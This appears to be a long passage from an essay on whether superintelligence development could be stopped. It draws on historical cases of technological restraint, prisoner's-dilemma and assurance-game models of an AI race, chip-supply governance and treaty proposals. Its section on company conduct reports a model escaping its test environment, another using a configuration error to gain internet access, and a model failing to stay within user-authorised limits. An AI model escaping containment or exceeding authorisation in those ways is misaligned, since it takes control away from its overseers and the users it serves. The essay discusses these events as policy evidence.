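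The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 more than 100 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under strict rules. According to Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), the riskier experiments required airlocks, special ventilation and microbes weakened so they would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health developed these rules into guidelines that it still updates. By 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

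Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing research until it is safer, but a poor one for giving up a technology. Most participants wanted to carry on the research, and the pause was easier to accept because everyone expected it to end.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Researchers in Oregon took stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys a few years later. Lovely writes that human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade, which is plausible, although nobody has shown that a cloned human embryo can develop into a healthy baby.

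Many countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban, so much of the restraint there comes from some states' laws and from the risk that doctors would lose their careers. But few people want a clone, and fertility treatment helps many couples who can't otherwise have children. Cloning shows that a restraint can last nearly 30 years when hardly anyone gains by breaking it.

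Editing an embryo's genes has more appeal, because it might prevent inherited disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two of his colleagues. He is the only scientist to have announced edited babies, who could pass the changes on to their own children. Lovely calls him the only scientist to genetically engineer humans, but doctors can legally edit the blood cells of patients with sickle-cell disease.

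The prison sentence may have deterred imitators, since nobody has announced another edited baby. But by the time the court acted, the children had been born, and a small team had broken the rule with techniques that many laboratories could use. Punishing a gene editor afterwards can still protect everyone else because one violation affects only a few families, whereas one violation of a ban on superintelligence might be enough to make the ban pointless.

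### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Governments have a far stronger reason to want nuclear weapons than doctors have to clone patients, because the weapons can deter an invasion. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy and his advisers feared that dozens of countries would acquire them. Only nine have them now, according to the newsletter Public.

South Africa got furthest before giving up nuclear weapons, building six bombs that it dismantled around 1990. Sweden did years of research before abandoning its programme in the 1960s, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end theirs. Governments made these decisions themselves, often under pressure from an ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave them some assurance that their neighbours would do the same, and international inspectors checked compliance. Lovely credits this deliberate diplomacy for the result.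 American protection also helped, since it gave countries such as South Korea a substitute for their own weapons.

Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, but the weapons already existed, and no major power has given them up. According to Lovely, the world has less than 20% as many warheads as in 1986, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish them all. The remaining warheads could still destroy many cities. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

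### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The nuclear powers gave up relatively little military strength by joining, because germs are hard to control on a battlefield and these countries had other ways to threaten an enemy.

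The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, and they turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth only in 1992.

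The convention had no inspectors, so other governments could suspect the Soviet Union of breaking it but couldn't easily prove it. Most countries seem to have kept their promise. But the convention allows medical and defensive research, which has made biologists more capable of producing dangerous germs than they were in 1975, so the restraint depends on how they choose to use that knowledge.

### Civil nuclear power

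Nuclear power is the case with the best figures. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares countries with access to much the same technology. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and came to generate about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany decided after Fukushima to close its remaining plants, and shut the last in April 2023.

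The United States never banned nuclear power. Its regulator kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Companies then almost stopped building them. AI Impacts estimates what the country gave up by supposing that, under different rules, nuclear plants could have replaced coal for 20% of its electricity and saved $20 per megawatt-hour. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so the saving would be

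0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But natural gas has taken over much of coal's share, and if nuclear power replaced gas instead of coal, AI Impacts expects almost no direct saving and about 2,000 fewer deaths.

So the benefits to society were large, but the profit available to a power company was much smaller. Closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was worth about $0.2 billion.

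These countries restricted the use of nuclear power, which also slowed its development. Engineers usually learn to build something more cheaply by building more of it, and they had fewer reactors to learn from. But France and others continued to use nuclear power, so the technology survived. A country that restricted it can still reverse that decision, as Belgium's parliament did in 2025 when it repealed the country's phase-out law.

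| What people gave up | Incentive to continue | Who enforced the restraint | How long it lasted | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Strong for scientists | Scientists themselves | About seven months | Use, briefly |
| Cloned babies | Weak | National laws and medical ethics | Since 1997 | Use, and perhaps the last steps of development |
| Gene-edited babies | Moderate | National laws and medical ethics | Until 2018, and apparently since 2019 | Most use |
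| Nuclear weapons in most countries | Strong | Governments, their allies and inspectors | Decades | Spread to more countries |
| Biological weapons | Moderate for nuclear powers | Each government, without inspectors | Since 1975, except where governments cheated | Open production |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Billions of euros a year | Voters | Since 1990 | Use in Italy |

### Was the atomic bomb inevitable?

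Altman took from Oppenheimer the remark that technology happens because it is possible, but the historian Philip Zelikow doubts that the atomic bomb was inevitable. Lovely quotes him as saying that if the United States hadn't built one during the Second World War, it isn't clear "when or possibly even if an atomic bomb ever is built".

Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, and the fear was exaggerated. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed judged Germany's capacity by the costs, staff and facilities of the Manhattan Project and concluded that a uranium bomb was technically and economically beyond its reach. Green Left's *We could have been nuke-free* (2019), a review of Peter Watson's book *Fallout*, goes further, stating that Germany had definitely stopped trying by 1942. If American leaders had known this, they might not have paid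 for the project.

The United States came close to neglecting the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn him about it. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* considers the argument that without their correspondence nobody would have built nuclear weapons, or at least not by mid-1945. But the letter achieved little at first. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) describes how the American programme spent three years under a badly run committee with few resources. British scientists sent the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, a report on their much better results, and he filed it away without showing it to his own scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. After he and others won over the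 government, it spent $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three, and far more than any other country committed.

Ord's history also contains the best evidence against Zelikow. The basic idea was easy to find once the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Within about a week of the news becoming public, three physicists independently realised that splitting atoms might set off a chain reaction. Szilard tried to persuade them to keep quiet, but a French team published. All five major powers in the war later started bomb programmes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but that isn't independent evidence, because its spies had obtained American designs and the United States had already shown that a bomb would work.

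The bomb also became much easier to build. Separating the type of uranium it needed from ordinary uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Soon after the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made fairly minor innovations that let centrifuges do the same job about 50 times more efficiently. Uranium is too common for anyone to control all of it for long. A government that had ignored the bomb in 1942 could therefore have built one far more cheaply 20 years later, and reactors built for electricity would also have produced plutonium, which it could have used instead of uranium.

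The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, warns that nobody can remove one cause from the past and know what would have followed. Even so, Zelikow's doubt about when the bomb would have been built is much more convincing than his doubt about whether it would have been built at all. The bomb would never have existed only if every capable government had kept ignoring a weapon that was getting cheaper, or if they had all agreed not to build it. But in Borretti's terms, the bomb was not 6-inevitable in 1939, even though it existed six years later, because leaving the American programme with its committee would probably have delayed it past 1945.

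### Attempts to study restraint systematically

People can easily pick cases that suit their argument, so some researchers have tried to collect them more carefully. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. It also lists others the group has not investigated, including genetically modified crops and fracking.

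Geoengineering looks like the most tempting of the three. According to AI Impacts, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming at a cost of $1–10 billion a year, and the benefits could reach $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Governments haven't done it because they don't know whether it is safe. Part of the reason they don't know is that most climate scientists have opposed the research and campaigners have blocked experiments. But the scientists' opposition was fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

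Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by other means. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests this happened because regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good, which gives them much more reason to refuse.

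AI Impacts thinks social norms are especially powerful when regulators can enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would risk going out of business, not just a fine. Accidents matter too, because opponents of a technology cite them for decades. But norms work less well against people who can work in secret, and AI Impacts's best example is Soviet biological weapons research.

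Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a much larger collection of technologies that people delayed or abandoned for all sorts of reasons. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it.

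One of Maas's examples is AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. That probably affected the timing of AI, but DARPA didn't stop out of fear that the machines would work, so it wasn't the kind of restraint that matters here. Maas accepts that motives are often hard to separate. Some projects ended because of treaties, public pressure or concern about risk, while others looked too expensive or unlikely to succeed.

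### Are these only delays?

A determinist could object that most of these restraints only postponed a technology. This is true of recombinant DNA and may prove true of human cloning. But any restraint still in place could turn out to be a delay, so the objection supports only the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually. Even a temporary restraint could be valuable, because it would give people more time to make superintelligence safe.

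Some past delays are a bad guide to AI, though. Lovely points out that the computing power to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had existed for more than a decade, but people didn't know whether training such a model was worthwhile. We can't expect that kind of delay again, because developers now know that larger models can make money.

### Was the temptation ever this strong?

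The difference in incentives is a more serious problem. AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who could have captured the benefits. Society gains from clean air or an early vaccine, but a power company can't charge everyone whose health benefits from cleaner air, whereas an AI company can charge its customers directly.

Maas also thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn any money, and a single institution could cancel the project. AI companies can sell each improved model on the way to superintelligence, and several are working on it at once. Nuclear weapons are the past technology that countries had the most similar incentive to build, and the most powerful countries kept theirs.

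Part of the comparison counts against the determinist. Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out AI Impacts' case studies, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody has a working design to copy. Lovely similarly thinks AGI should be easier to restrict than fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because nobody yet depends on AGI.

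Self-interest could also lead developers to stop, if they believed a superintelligence that escaped control could kill them. The people AI Impacts studied, by contrast, gave something up to avoid harming others. However, developers may think the danger is small, or that they can manage it better than their rivals.

But partial success might not be enough. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so closing half the plants removes about half the danger, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. Nine countries have the weapons today, so roughly three quarters of the programmes didn't lead to a lasting arsenal. Suppose ten groups could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 75% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten would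 hold back is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A treaty could make that chance much higher by making the groups' decisions depend on one another, but it would have to bind all ten.

### A biased sample

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often restraint succeeds. Maas has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation. Even if all of them were genuine, the success rate would depend on whether there had been 200 attempts or 20,000. AI Impacts searched for promising examples of restraint, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but leaves out failed attempts.

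Maas argues that there is also a bias in the other direction. The weapons that countries built are well known, while the ones they rejected are mentioned only in footnotes or secret files. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though people at the time thought it could. He concludes that restraint has been more common than most people suppose. This is probably right, but the missing cases make it impossible to tell how much more common.

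The cases are still evidence that restraint is possible, since one genuine example is enough to establish that, and South Africa had nuclear weapons and dismantled them. But estimating the probability of superintelligence would require similar cases, in which several rivals were close to a technology they all expected to be enormously profitable and all of them stopped, and the collections contain no clear example.

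## Could rival companies and states stop?

Rival companies and states could stop, because only a few of them can build the most advanced AI, and all of them depend on chips that even fewer companies can make. So far they have only slowed down. Leading developers held back models or training several times in 2026, for periods of eleven days to about four months, and the US government has refused to make them do more. Whether companies and states could agree to a longer stop depends largely on what they believe about the danger and about one another.

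### How competition can remove a choice

Barnett and colleagues' claim that nobody can forgo a decisive advantage needs a mechanism. Dafoe proposed one in 2015 called military–economic adaptationism, the theory that economic and military competition forces societies onto a largely fixed technological path. In this theory, societies that adopt a new technology become richer or stronger, then conquer the others, outsell them or frighten them into adopting it too. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the technology, even if most people would rather have done without it.

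Japan's rulers could refuse Western technology only while foreign powers left them alone. They cut off most foreign trade in the 1630s, and for two centuries no stronger power forced them to reopen it. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand access. Japan industrialised within a few decades, and in 1905 its navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet.

Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. People may have a lot of control over a technology in one country over a few years, but competition among many rival societies may erase most of the differences their choices made over centuries. His theory therefore gives more support to the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually than to the claim that it will arrive by 2035.

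The mechanism also works only if a technology benefits whoever adopts it. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, the first country to build one would gain nothing by being first. Countries might still race because they expected an advantage, but they would be acting on a mistaken belief, which they could correct before it was too late.

Competition is also weaker where someone has authority over the competitors. A drug company can't beat its rivals by skipping safety trials, because regulators would keep its drug off the market. A national law could ease the same kind of pressure on AI companies. States have no government above them, so they would need a treaty and some way to check that everyone kept it.

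Antitrust law currently discourages rival AI companies from agreeing to stop. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that their leaders had broken antitrust law by publicly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Whatever the court decides, legislators could add an exception to the antitrust laws for safety agreements.

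### "If we don't, someone else will"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of the race argument in an essay on November 30, 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Huamani reports that in July, employees of several leading developers had acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" in a joint statement that asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

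The argument is that a developer who stops makes no difference, because a rival will build the same thing, and that the rival would build it less safely or use it worse. The first claim depends on how far behind the rival is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the developers who carried on kept to their current pace, those gaps would limit how much a stop could delay the most advanced AI.

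| Who stops | Who takes the lead | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US company | Another US company | A few months at most |
| All US companies | Chinese companies | About 6 to 12 months |
| All US and Chinese companies | Developers elsewhere, or secret projects | Possibly many years |

The actual delays may be longer than these, because followers slow down when the leader stops. They copy the leader's methods, train on its models' answers and raise money by pointing to its success, so they lose some of that help. The claim that someone else will build superintelligence anyway is therefore roughly true over a few years if one company stops, but much less true if the United States and China both stop.

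The claim about safety has a different weakness. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers then pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example also makes its rivals race towards it. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set the example from second place.

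### Two payoff tables

The race argument can be modeled as a game in which two sides each choose whether to race or stop, without knowing what the other will choose. The usual version assumes that each side likes racing alone best (4), then both stopping (3), then both racing (2), and likes stopping alone least (1). The table shows the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
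|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival stops, a side gets 4 points by racing and 3 by stopping. If its rival races, the side gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is better by one point either way, so neither side needs to guess what the other will do. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped.

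Now suppose each side thinks superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, including itself. Each side then ranks joint restraint first (4) and racing alone second (3). The other two payoffs stay the same.

| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The best choice now depends on p, the probability that the rival stops:

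expected payoff from stopping = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

expected payoff from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Stopping is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, which is true when p is above one half. A side that is 60% sure its rival will stop expects 2.8 from stopping and 2.6 from racing, so it should stop. At 40% it expects 2.2 from stopping and 2.4 from racing, so it should race. If both sides expect a race, both will race and both expectations will prove correct, even though each side would have stopped if it had trusted the other.

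The threshold of one half comes from treating the four ranks as equally spaced amounts. In general, let g be how much better joint restraint is than racing alone, and let l be how much worse stopping alone is than racing too. Stopping is then better when

p > l / (g + l)

Here g is what a side gains by stopping if its rival also stops, and l is what it loses by stopping alone. If g is 9 and l is 1, a side should stop even if it thinks there is only an 11% chance that its rival will. If g is 1 and l is 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone has a low threshold. They lose little by stopping alone, because a rival's superintelligence would be fatal whether or not their own side had built one too. Someone who thinks the winner could control its superintelligence and use it to dominate the loser has a high threshold.

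### Which table is right?

Both tables can describe the same machines and companies. They differ in whether the parties believe that winning the race would be worse than having no race. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti argues that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can people in China, and that both have more in common with each other than with any machine. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne likewise argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that could strip every state of its sovereignty.

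They are right about the payoffs if superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But the rivals will stop only if each believes this and believes that the other does too. If one government thinks it could control a superintelligence, it is in the prisoner's dilemma and will race. Once the other government realizes that its rival will race, it will race too, even if it agrees with Borretti.

Some leaders may fit neither table. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Someone who believes that may prefer a race to joint restraint. Such a leader isn't trapped in a race, and promises from China wouldn't change his choice unless he first changed his mind about the danger.

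Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, people can change the payoffs. If a law fined a company more than one point for racing, stopping would be better for it whatever its rivals did. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's view that only a law can make every company comply, quoted in *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan.

An agreement to stop can also hold if the two sides choose again every year. Suppose each side stops for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other breaks the agreement. A side that breaks it gains one point this year, getting 4 instead of 3, and loses one point in every later year, getting 2 instead of 3. If each year matters a fraction w as much as the one before, the later losses add up to w / (1 − w), which is more than the one-point gain whenever w is above one half. So two sides that care enough about the future can keep an agreement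 without trusting each other. This stops working if cheating is hard to detect, or if one year of secret racing is enough to win for good.

Stopping is harder with more players. In the assurance game, suppose that a side is 90% sure that each rival will stop, that the rivals decide independently, and that stopping is a mistake if even one of them races. With six rivals, the chance that all of them stop is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the side should stop. With seven, the chance falls to about 48%, so the side should race.

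### What makes a stop practicable

There are few rivals for now. Borretti counts only two companies at the very front, both in the same city, and writes that each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. So few people can make such advances that they keep moving between companies. A more cautious count would add Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies, but the United States and China could still regulate almost all of them. Borretti doesn't consider any other country, or even Europe as a whole, to be in the race.

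Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A few governments acting together could therefore decide how many new AI chips are made and who receives them.

The United States already uses this power against China. In November 2026 it tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The United States is doing this to win the race, but governments could use much the same licences and records to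 enforce a limit on everyone.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. One site can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs power lines, cooling equipment and a building that satellites can photograph. An inspector who knew how many chips a country had bought could compare that number with the number in its declared data centres.

### What makes it harder each year

Better algorithms steadily weaken any limit based on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, training that takes 180 units of compute today would take about one unit in five years. A limit that safely ruled out superintelligence today might not rule it out in 2031 unless governments kept lowering it, and a lower limit would cover a larger number of ordinary computers.

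Open-weight models cause a different problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. If governments stopped all large training runs tomorrow, people around the world would still have models that were recently close to the best, and could keep improving them on a smaller scale.

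The hardest part of an agreement to stop is verifying it. Inspectors can count chips in a building more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing, because training a forbidden model and serving millions of customers can look similar from outside. Companies and armies won't readily let foreign inspectors read their software. A country could also spread its training across many small sites, or hide chips it bought before the agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

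The American export controls may eventually make a joint limit harder too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply. He guesses that China is many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If it catches up, governments will no longer be able to enforce an agreement solely through the companies that now dominate chipmaking.

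### Proposals for a stop

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, thinks the chip supply makes it practical to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence. He wants governments to take four steps:

- Make developers measure and report the compute they use to train and run AI.
- Set hard caps on that compute, and enforce them through law and through security features built into the chips.
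- Hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.
- Regulate other systems according to their risk.

Aguirre wants a cap on running AI as well as on training it, because a system that works hundreds of times faster than people could be dangerous even if training it took little compute. Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Developers could avoid this liability by building what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, a very capable system that can't act on its own could still help find new medicines. Companies could keep most of their business, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a ban on AI. But customers will pay for autonomy, so companies would always have a reason to push against the limits. Aguirre thinks what's missing is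 political will.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, but it doesn't specify how to achieve the prohibition. Browne signed it, along with more than 800 other prominent people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. RUSI published Browne's plan for achieving the prohibition, in which Britain would ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other states. Britain could start such a coalition, but the ban would do little until the United States and China joined.

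Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that starts with those two countries. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor smaller runs above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit would be about a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models. Countries would move all but very small clusters of AI chips to monitored sites.

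The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is meant to deal with better algorithms, but it is also the most troubling part of the draft. Research needs much less equipment than training does, so inspectors would have to find out what a few people were discussing or trying on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have been sufficient when they wrote it, but they warn that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

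### What the companies have done

If the race argument is right, we should expect companies to hold back only if their rivals do too. Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this well. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that a new version of its safety policy dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

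Later in the year, however, both leading companies held back without waiting for each other. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training restarted on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, after tightening its security and cutting off its models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

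OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a more capable version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June 2026 |
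| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a better version followed in under two months |
| Anthropic | The main training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |

Anthropic's delay from November to January is the most interesting of these because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company wanted to secure its model weights better and improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time. It says it will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

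Sceptics have good reasons to discount this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Its existing products kept coming out on schedule. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company also disclosed a delay to investors before its stock market debut, and a false disclosure would be legally risky.

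It is also unclear whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A pause that reassures customers and protects valuable secrets may be good business. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing failures that it had to fix anyway. Holding back Mythos is better evidence of a sacrifice. techtrenches.dev quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so.

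So a company near the front can slow down for weeks or months and survive, contrary to the crudest version of the race argument, but that doesn't show it could stop for years. The length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow for rivals' models by a little over a quarter in six weeks, but eightfold in a year. A company that stopped for six weeks could catch up fairly easily, but one that stopped for a year might lose most of its customers.

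The companies now say openly that they want limits that apply to everyone. The day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Ya Libnan relays an Axios report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models.

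These calls don't reveal which payoff table the companies are in, because in both tables each side does better if both hold back than if both race. The companies may also have other motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford to comply with new rules and small ones often can't. He may be right about who would benefit, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still slow the race, just as licensing doctors protects both their incomes and their patients.

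### What the governments have done

No government has required any of this. There were still no new laws when Ya Libnan reprinted the column in early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his term for AI in general). He also said that the bad elements needed careful management.

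The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the talks to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

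None of these measures limits how capable AI may become. Each side can warn the other about an accident and still keep racing. Neither side gives up much by keeping a human involved in military decisions, and neither could easily check whether the other had done so. According to AsiaOne, Bessent praised the agreement and said in the same interview that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report from China's official news agency that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's appeal is compatible with the assurance game, but it is also easy for the country that is behind to make.

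The talks may still matter, because in the assurance game each side mainly needs reasons to believe that the other would stop. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began modestly, with a hotline set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. If an AI agreement takes nine years of similar preparation, it would come in about 2035, which may be too late.

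### A delay is different from an end

So far, companies have only delayed AI development, and most of what they propose would also only delay it. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If each generation of models would otherwise take six months, and the wait added a full three months to each, ten generations would take seven and a half years instead of five. The extra time would be valuable for safety research, but the tenth generation would still be built.

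OpenAI proposes rules for building superintelligence in stages, with a ceiling on how far it may exceed people. The ceiling makes the proposal sound more like a permanent stop, but developers could raise it by proving that their safeguards work. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit superintelligence from the start, but it also sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it too might turn out to be a delay.

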